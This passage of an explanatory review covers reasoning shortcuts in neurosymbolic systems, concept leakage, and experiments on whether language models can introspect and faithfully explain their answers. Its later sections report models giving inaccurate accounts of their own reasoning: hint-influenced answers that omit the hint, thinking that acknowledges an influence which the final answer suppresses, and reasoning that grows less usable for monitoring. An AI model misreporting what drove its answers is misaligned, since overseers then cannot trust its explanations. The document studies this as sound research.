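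If the rule used the sum of the two bits instead, the reversed mapping would fail on two zeros, because it would give 2 rather than 0, and only the intended mapping would fit. Whether a shortcut exists therefore depends on how much can be inferred from an answer about the concepts behind it.

Processing the pictures one at a time also rules out many mistakes. A network that processes both at once could map each of the four possible pairs to any of the four, which allows 4⁴ = 256 mappings. Marconato and colleagues show that 16 of these fit the XOR data perfectly, and 15 of those 16 are wrong.

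### Pedestrians as red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes the same fault in a self-driving car. The rule requires the car to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network should output these as two concepts, but it learns to output "red light" for both. The car still stops whenever it should, even on a training set that covers every combination of lights and pedestrians.

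When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that it stopped for a red light. A passenger can see that this is false, but an auditor with only the log can't, because the log shows a red light and a rule to stop for one.

The car drives incorrectly only when the rules change. Suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network labels a person on the road as a red light, so the ambulance doesn't stop during an emergency.

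Formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a system has some property, can miss the error too. If a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians relies on the network's "pedestrian" symbol, it covers only the pedestrians the network labels as pedestrians. The grid agent's guarantee about ghosts is limited in the same way.

### Counting shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues formally define reasoning shortcuts by comparing the true concepts in an input with those the network outputs. Let *g* be a combination of true concepts, *α* the mapping from true concepts to the network's concepts, and *β* the rules that turn concepts into an answer. A mapping is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination of concepts, but the rules still give the same answer as they would for the true concepts, *β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*), for every combination in the training data.

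The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that meet this condition, minus one for the intended mapping. If the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any mapping, the network can map *M* combinations that lead to the same answer onto one another in *M*ᴹ ways, and multiplying these numbers across the answers gives the total. In the XOR task, two combinations lead to each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings fit. In the driving task with only the two concepts, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", so 3³ = 27 mappings fit and 26 of them are shortcuts. For the XOR of three bits, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit.

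This count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, what the training procedure rewards, and which mappings the network can learn. It doesn't depend on how the system carries out its reasoning, so replacing one kind of logic engine with another leaves these shortcuts in place.

If the count is zero, the data can be enough to identify the intended meaning. Marconato and colleagues review a theorem that, in this case, any system that fits the answers as well as possible must have the right concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, inputs that determine which concepts are present, and concepts that determine the answer. It also assumes that spreading probability over concepts that imply different answers cannot increase the reasoner's confidence in an answer.

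With limited data the guarantee is weaker. Marconato and colleagues cite a result by Wang and colleagues for tasks such as adding digits, where one network reads each of *k* pictures separately. The bound on the error in the concepts shrinks only as the *k*-th root of the error in the answers. For two pictures, cutting the answer error a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold. The result requires that *k* copies of one digit never give the same answer as *k* copies of another. XOR fails this condition, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

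### Answer accuracy and concept accuracy

Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of neurosymbolic system. DeepProbLog reasons with probabilities, Logic Tensor Networks use a logic with degrees of truth, and Semantic Loss penalises a network during training when its outputs break the rules. The researchers first trained each system on the XOR of three bits and on adding two handwritten digits, using data that included every combination of concepts. They kept 30 runs of each in which the answers were nearly perfect. All the XOR runs had learned a shortcut, as had 83 to 100 per cent of the addition runs, depending on the system.

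When the systems had to handle each bit or digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared from both tasks. For XOR, the odd number of bits probably helped. If the same mapping applies to every bit, swapping 0 and 1 changes the answer for three bits but not for two, so the result may not carry over to the two-bit task.

They then kept this separate handling but removed some of the data. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight pairs of even digits and eight of odd ones. The table gives F1 scores for this task and two others, on a scale from 0 to 100. The entropy penalty in the table is a training term that pushes the network to use all the concepts about equally often.

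| Task and training | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, answers only | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, plus concept labels and entropy penalty | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, answers only | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, plus concept labels and entropy penalty | Semantic Loss | 99.4 | 41.5 |
| Sums only | Semantic Loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
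| Sums and products | Semantic Loss | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving, answers only | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, plus entropy penalty | DeepProbLog | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving, plus concept labels | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, systems whose answers were almost perfect misidentified nearly every digit. Random guessing would have identified more digits correctly, so these systems had learned a consistent but wrong mapping from images to digits. Someone who saw only their answers would have no reason to distrust their explanations.

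The driving task uses BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score of 39.4, because the concepts are hard to recognise in any case. A network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3. Shortcuts could therefore account for roughly 20 points of the shortfall, and the rest has other causes, including poor labels. For left turns, many images that showed the relevant concepts were labelled as not showing them.

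Newer work has extended the range of tasks more than it has changed these findings. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives the example of a system that must say whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. It can answer perfectly after reducing every digit to 0 or 1, so that a 7 and a 3 become the same concept. Marra and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the only training signal is that, in a set of three pictured digits, the first two must add up to the third. A network can satisfy this rule by reading every picture as 0.

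Marconato and colleagues' overview, revised in August 2026, lists ten remedies for shortcuts and the tasks on which researchers have tried them. Researchers had tried four on the driving task, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues also say that shortcuts are common in benchmarks, but that it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications.

Shortcuts also affect agents that learn by trial and error. The overview describes work by Umili and colleagues on an agent that has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The agent can reach the pickaxe and the gem in either order, so it can learn to swap their labels. The swap doesn't hurt its performance, but if the agent explained its route, it would say it was heading for the gem while walking towards the pickaxe. A new task that required only the gem would expose the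 mistake.

### Concept labels and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to pay people to label the concepts in the training data. In the two-bit XOR task with one shared mapping, a single correctly labelled picture rules out the reversed reading. But in the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA allow about 2.1 million combinations, although many, such as a clear road with an obstacle on it, cannot occur.

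Concept labels can also lower the answer score. On the driving task, it fell by about three points while the concept score rose by 21. On MNIST-EvenOdd, concept labels alone had almost no effect on DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Labels for every digit would have made the models learn the digits correctly, so the labels presumably covered only some of them.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tests a method that reduces the labelling work by using a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes. The network assigns a new picture to the concept whose examples it most resembles. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, this can be as effective as full labelling if pictures of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation. The method worked on arithmetic and on puzzles with coloured shapes, but did not remove every shortcut from the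 driving task.

The other approach is to let a large pretrained model write the labels. This saves people time, but such models can misidentify even basic visual concepts, and Marra and colleagues warn that the new system may inherit the pretrained model's errors.

Training on several tasks at once can replace concept labels if the tasks complement each other. Suppose a system learns only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If it must also predict whether the first digit is larger, this mapping fails on the second pair, but the system can still get both tasks right with a different wrong mapping, by reading 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 instead.

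The overview proposes also supplying the products, 20 and 6, and claims that only the intended mapping then fits, which is not quite right. The system could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither sums nor products depend on order. Sums, products and the comparison together do settle all four digits. In this example, well-chosen data would take less work. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 identifies the 5 and therefore the 4, and adding 5 + 3 = 8 identifies the other two digits.

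In the 2023 experiment on sums and products, all three systems reached concept scores above 98 when they learned both. Each extra task needs its own set of right answers, and somebody has to find tasks that together rule out the shortcuts. Arithmetic offers many such tasks, but a second task for a driving system is less obvious.

An expert can sometimes edit the rules instead. Adding a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once would stop the network from classifying a pedestrian as a red light in any scene with a green light. This helps only if the data include such scenes. It also doesn't work for tasks like addition, whose rules an expert cannot sensibly edit.

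Methods that need neither labels nor extra tasks take less effort but are less reliable. One such method trains the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which makes it less likely to merge different things into one concept. It does not prevent the network from swapping concepts, because a network that consistently maps 0 to "1" and 1 to "0" can still reconstruct both digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone left the concept scores at 0.1 or lower.

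People can also correct concepts while a system is in use, but this works badly if they do not know about the shortcut. Suppose the reversed XOR system receives a 1 and a 0, reads them as 0 and 1, and correctly answers 1. If a user notices the first mistake and changes that bit to 1, the system has two ones and now answers 0. The answer becomes right again only after the user corrects the second bit. If the network has only swapped concepts, a person can fix all the errors at once by renaming them, but renaming cannot separate pedestrians from red lights once the network has merged them.

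All these remedies assume that the rules are given and correct. If a system also learns its rules, it can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules, and there are many more shortcuts. Concept labels can then make the concepts accurate without ensuring that the system learns the right rules.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model relies on concept labels from the start. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as an encoder that turns an input into concept scores, followed by a classifier that turns those scores into an answer. The classifier is usually a simple learned formula rather than rules written by people. It is supposed to receive only the scores, so a list of them should explain the answer.

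However, the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose a network outputs 0.95 for "red light" when there is also a pedestrian in the scene, and 0.85 when there is not. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept is perfectly accurate. But the classifier can learn to use the difference, and an explanation that reports only "red light: yes" leaves out the pedestrian. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that, unlike a reasoning shortcut, leakage can occur when every concept is correct.

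*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In task leakage, a predicted concept gives the classifier more information about the answer than the true concept would. In inter-concept leakage, a predicted concept carries extra information about other concepts, as in the pedestrian example.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both forms in four designs, where a score of zero means no leakage. For task leakage, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. Each design was trained only once, so the small gap between the last two may be due to chance.

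The fourth design, an energy-based model, had a leakage score of only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A list of its concepts would therefore describe the image without explaining how the model reached its answer. A low leakage score is good evidence of fidelity only if the answer depends on the concepts.

Developers can block much of this hidden information by rounding each score to yes or no before the classifier receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses such "hard" models and the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If the list of concepts leaves out something that matters, a classifier restricted to that list cannot use it. Rounding also doesn't prevent reasoning shortcuts, since the yes-or-no values can themselves be wrong.

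Neurosymbolic systems that apply fixed rules to yes-or-no symbols have the same protection. Those that pass probabilities to the rules, as Scallop does, may still leak hidden information, though it probably has less influence on fixed rules than it would on a trained classifier.

Leakage is still difficult to measure in practice. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

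### Whether an agent could notice its own shortcut

An agent cannot detect a shortcut from its success rate, because the shortcut gives the right answers. Marconato and colleagues report that neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly, so an agent usually cannot detect a shortcut from its confidence either.

The agent could use its rules to work out whether a shortcut is possible. The program countrss, included in the software for *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead checks whether the rules and data allow only the intended mapping. Checking that no two concepts can be swapped is not enough, because a longer cycle may remain, such as reading 1 as 2, 2 as 3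 and 3 as 1.

These calculations require a list of the true concept combinations behind the training data. An agent trained only on answers doesn't have that list, so someone would have to supply it, or the agent would have to make an assumption, for example that every combination occurs. The counting program also assumes that the network handles separate objects separately. Even then, a positive count shows only that the task allows shortcuts, and the agent may still have learned the right concepts.

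An agent could get evidence about its own concepts by comparing several networks trained on the same answers. A method called bears trains a group of 5 to 10 networks and rewards them for finding different concepts that still give the right answers. On the driving task, one network might label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Their labels differ for those two concepts but match for green lights, so their average is uncertain only where the data don't determine what a concept means. Bears requires training several networks, but a newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one and matched or beat bears in tests of how well confidence reflected accuracy.

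A single network of the usual kind cannot express this doubt properly because it treats the concepts as independent. In the XOR task, an agent that sees a picture of 1 followed by a picture of 0, and knows about the reversed reading, should give a probability of one half to "1, 0" and one half to "0, 1". If it treats the bits as independent and gives each an even chance of being 1, all four pairs get a quarter, so half of its probability supports the wrong answer. Training for correct answers therefore pushes such a network to commit to one reading, and *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes that the network has no evidence for preferring the one it chooses.

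Disagreement between networks is good evidence of a shortcut if all of them fit the answers almost perfectly. Otherwise, they may disagree because some are badly trained. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, since all the networks may have learned the same one. The method works best when there are many shortcuts and training pushes the networks towards different ones.

The agent can use its uncertainty to ask for help. In experiments that Marconato and colleagues describe, the bears method picked the most uncertain concepts for people to label, and this repaired the concepts with fewer labels than picking by an ordinary system's confidence. The agent needs the labels because its networks can show that two readings fit equally well, but not which one is right. Until someone supplies them, the car could at most explain that it stopped for either a red light or a pedestrian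 and cannot tell which.

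## Experiments on language models that report their own reasons

In the driving and arithmetic systems, the neural part outputs a label for each thing it recognises. It does more in many current agents, where a language model turns a person's request into a plan, a database query or a short program. A solver then carries this out by following fixed rules.

### A language model that translates for a solver

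Suppose a clinic manager types, "Get the samples to the lab before the rush, and keep the driver's day short." The language model translates this into formal statements that the van must arrive by 08:00 and that the driving time should be as short as possible. The solver then finds a route. If the manager asks why the van skips the pharmacy, the solver can show that every route through the pharmacy arrives after 08:00. Anyone can check this by requiring a stop at the pharmacy and rerunning the solver.

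The manager might also ask, "Why 08:00?" The solver received that number and has no record of where it came from. The language model can answer, but its answer is its own report of how it chose the time. It may write that the rush usually starts at eight when it had copied the time from an unrelated message earlier in the conversation.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into Python or Datalog code before solving it, and calls the result faithful by construction. This holds for the steps from code to answer, but it does not explain why the model wrote that code. Rombach and colleagues want language models to draft formal constraints from the text of regulations and symbolic methods to check the drafts, but they consider doing this reliably an open research problem. Some checks are easy to automate, such as whether two constraints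 contradict each other, but consistent constraints can still misrepresent the regulation.

The experiments below test, without a solver, whether language models can report their own states and reasons at all. An honest answer to "Why 08:00?" depends on that ability.

### Two definitions of introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) calls a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps and wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan do not count this description as introspection, because it most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

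They accept a second case, involving the model's sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible next word a score *z*, and the software picks a word with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two words score 2 and 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 0.5, but only 1.9 times as likely at 1.5. High temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

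Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini, which had no direct access to its temperature, to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the temperature was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and correctly answered "low". The report met their definition because the temperature had influenced the sentence, which had in turn influenced the answer. They offer this as an example and did not measure how often Gemini answers correctly.

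In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too broad. They give the example of someone whose temperature is taken during sleep and who is shown the thermometer afterwards. That person can correctly report a fever, but only by reading an instrument that anyone else could read. They instead require privileged access, which means the model must report on itself more reliably than an outsider who uses no more computation, though its reports need not be perfect.

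The stricter definition is more useful for judging self-explanations. If an outsider who reads the same text can explain an agent's choice as well as the agent can, the agent's own account adds nothing, and a separate program could write it.

### Judging one's own temperature

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). Whatever the real setting was, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

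A second study kept only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Each model judged its own temperature straight after writing a sentence. It also judged the temperature of sentences that it or another model had written earlier. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models did no better on their own temperature than on another model's.

This is good evidence that a confident self-report can be based only on the style of the text, but weak evidence about other internal states, because temperature is a special case. The software applies it after the network has produced its scores, so only the text could give the network any sign of it. Song and colleagues leave open that larger or specially trained models might do better on other questions.

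### Injecting a concept into a model

A fairer test would use a state inside the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted such states. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations when a model read a request to talk about a certain word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference represented the word's concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

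An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition prevents the model from working out what happened by reading its own words, as Gemini did with its temperature.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one, but some variants trained to avoid refusals did. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

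A model that succeeds at this test has used information from inside the network that a reader of its text would not have. But the test does not compare the model with an outsider who can examine the activations, so it does not show that the model meets Song and colleagues' condition about the amount of computation required.

The failures matter more to somebody who wants explanations from an agent. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The long explanation in the prompt also helped the model detect injected concepts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model seemed to notice the injected concept in only 2 of 50 trials. The clinic's manager would not know what kind of interference to ask about.

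Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report can follow the model's internal state and still be wrong about what happened. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as if it were the model's reply. When asked, the model called the reply an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the reply, the model accepted "bread" as intentional, although it had not chosen the word in either case.

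### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. This is useful confirmation from outside Anthropic. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept, and excluded garbled or off-topic answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
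|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of naming the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept had been injected. If the models could tell what had been injected, their wrong guesses should at least resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then name it by other means. The continuing injection makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, which would explain the correct guesses.

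They supported this by placing the injected word in the conversation beforehand, as a reply from the model. This raised the rate at which Qwen correctly named the word by up to 17.7 percentage points, but raised its detection rate by no more than 11.4.

The detection rates include some false agreement. At many layers, the injected model answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it responded more strongly to questions about itself, Qwen agreed in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that layer, so some detection seems to remain, but less than the table suggests.

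The models' reports also left out information that their networks contained. For trials where the models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald used the middle layers to estimate the odds of a "yes" answer over a "no". These odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed them. In those trials, an outsider with access to the activations could learn more than the model reported, which is the opposite of privileged access.

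An agent with this ability might correctly warn that something had disturbed its translation but give the wrong cause. A reader who found that the warning was correct would probably trust the stated cause too.

### Predicting one's own answers

A model can also have knowledge about itself without reporting on its activations, by predicting what it will do. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, test this with Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks with 796 items in total. The model has to

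- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of a reply it has not yet written
- predict its choice in an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning, without doing the reasoning
- work out which of five similar questions led to a given reply of its own
- write indirect clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word.

Naphade and colleagues tested ten models and also had them predict each other. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). All ten models scored above 90 per cent on the secret-word task, so it hardly separates them. Predicting a single word was harder, with scores between 38 and 60 per cent.

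The dilemma task comes closest to what Song and colleagues ask for, because a prediction that takes little compute replaces a long computation. Suppose a model chooses option A in 80 per cent of runs when it reasons first, but in only 50 per cent when it answers immediately. If it predicts 70 per cent without reasoning, it has predicted part of the change that reasoning makes. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern, with predictions much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

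A less interesting explanation is that asking a model to predict its choice may make it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that in one layer it spread its attention more widely over the text when predicting than when answering directly. Copying this wider pattern into the direct answer reproduced about 24 per cent of the difference between the two. One would expect this result if the model were considering the dilemma more carefully, even if it were not examining itself.

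The comparison between models is also open to doubt, because the other models had no special training on the model they were predicting. Lederman and Mahowald describe a stricter test by Binder and colleagues, who trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and found that the first still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. According to Comșa and Shanahan, that advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

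*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests whether a model can act on its own lack of knowledge. In a text-based game, characters put objects into containers while others, including the model's own character, leave and re-enter the room. The model may have to name what is in a container. It gains a point for a right answer and loses half a point if it asks a teammate first. It should ask when its character left the room while others stayed behind, since they may have changed the contents, and answer directly when it saw the final contents itself.

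Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, none did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, although several recent models matched people at tracking what a teammate knew. When they could write out their reasoning, several recent models matched the ten human players at both.

The game does not require access to activations, because the story contains everything needed to work out what the player has seen. Models that succeeded did so through text that a reader could also follow. This suggests having the clinic's model write out what the request leaves unspecified before translating it. The model might then find that nobody has said when the rush starts, and ask.

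### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A language model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, may omit what influenced its answer, which limits its usefulness as an explanation. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023. As Young recounts, they added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and the models' answers shifted towards the cue while their reasoning never mentioned it. In 2024, Advait Sarkar published a workshop paper titled *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Both papers predate most of today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering.

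Later tests use the same idea. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. A model whose reasoning acknowledges the hint for 8 of 20 changed answers scores 40 per cent. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent.

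Young tested 12 downloadable reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information the model should not have had. In 41,832 runs, the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged the "consistency" hints least often, in 35.5 per cent of cases.

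These figures depend on the scoring method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between the best and the worst is probably real.

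Which text the reader sees also matters. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text followed by a shorter answer for the user. By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in the answer. Some of the gap would arise without suppression, because a short answer has less room for such details. The companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), also distinguishes acknowledgement, which requires only words related to the hint, from faithfulness. A model that mentions a hint and claims to ignore it would pass the keyword count. Still, an agent that stores only its final answers would lose most of the evidence about what influenced them.

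Models may be least likely to mention influences that seem harmless. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A delivery time found in an earlier message looks helpful, so it might well be missing from the model's stated reasoning.

Newer models do not necessarily do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that written reasoning is less useful for monitoring GPT-6 Astra than it was for monitoring its predecessor.

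### Explanations that help predict the next answer

While hint tests look for omissions, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, as a faithful explanation should. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its judgement. Other language models then predict its judgement of a patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

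The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is the gain divided by the original error rate, 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations improved the predictions.

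The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access. This is some of the best evidence for such access, because the other models had to explain the same answer to the same question.

In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning that it led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In general, however, the misleading cases did not look like attempts to hide social bias. In predictions of a person's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex,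 race or age did not.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations by somewhat older models also helped people and language models predict answers to altered yes-or-no questions. For the language models, reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than a justification written afterwards. The average gains from reasoning and justification were 0.30 and 0.32 for a weaker predicting model, and 0.15 and 0.16 for a stronger one. If the reasoning were a much closer record than the justification of how the model reached its answer, it would probably have helped more.

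These results are compatible with the low rates in the hint tests, because a model may describe its usual criteria fairly well and still omit an unusual influence on one answer. The clinic's agent might say, "I take 'before the rush' to mean before eight." That rule could correctly predict how the agent will translate the next ten requests, even if the agent copied the time from a message on this occasion. Prediction tests therefore measure an explanation's value as a global explanation better than its fidelity to one decision.

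### Training a model to describe its computations

Developers could train models to give better reports. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, chose Llama-3.1-8B as the model to explain and trained copies of it, as well as other models, to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a certain pattern in the network? For a pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
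- What happens to the output if researchers replace some of the activations with those from a different input?
- Would the answer change without a certain part of the input, such as "Hint: B"?

The correct answers used for training came from existing analysis tools. For the question about the hint, the answer came from rerunning the model without the hint, so a model trained this way learns to report exactly what was missing in the hint tests.

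The table shows results for the first question. The middle column shows how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions of patterns left out of training. The last column shows how well descriptions of a less familiar kind of activation predicted the network's real activity. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference | Prediction of activity |
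|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five settings | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training nearly doubled the match with the references but improved the prediction of activity much less. Llama-3.1-8B also explained itself better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B explained it, especially on unfamiliar activations. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, and report the same pattern for the other two kinds of question. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B explained it about as well as it explained itself, so the advantage seems to come from having a similar network rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also find that explanations tend to be better when the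 explaining model is more similar to the model it explains.

They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the model that explains is a trained copy of the unchanged model it describes. An agent could still use such a copy as a separate explainer, which Beyer and colleagues' definition of self-explainability would allow. The developers would need tens of thousands of training examples, and the copy would learn any mistakes the analysis tools made. If they later updated the translating model, they would have to check whether the explainer still described it accurately.

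### From test questions to a working agent

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers planted the cause themselves or chose which feature to change, which let them tell a true report from a false one. Nobody has a list of everything that influenced a working agent, so we cannot use the rate at which models acknowledge planted hints to calculate the share of the agent's explanations that are faithful. The agent may face such influences much more or much less often than models do in these tests.

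The tests also mostly asked for short answers, such as yes or no, or one of four options. A translation into formal statements can contain dozens of choices, each with its own cause. A model that reports one cause correctly in 40 per cent of cases might do much worse at explaining a whole translation, or better if most of the choices follow plainly from the request. None of these experiments tested how well models explain whole translations.

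Working agents also run for longer than the short exchanges in Lindsey's experiments, which do not show that a model could recover its earlier activations after many further steps. If the manager asks about the 08:00 limit an hour later, the model may be working only from the text of the conversation, like any other reader. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a language model can continue another model's conversation as if it had written it. If the agent has switched to a different model in the meantime, the new one could still explain the choice of time in the first person, as if it had made it.

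The developers can investigate what led to a translation without relying on introspection. They change the input and run the language model again, much as the grid agent removed one ghost at a time. If the 08:00 limit disappears when they delete the earlier message but stays when they delete "before the rush", the message was probably the source. They would have to repeat each test, because the model may translate the same request differently each time, and a long conversation contains many passages to delete. Deleting one passage at a time can also fail. If the message and the phrase were each enough on their own to produce the 08:00 limit, it stays whichever one they remove, and the developers could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

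## Experiments on what readable policies cost in performance

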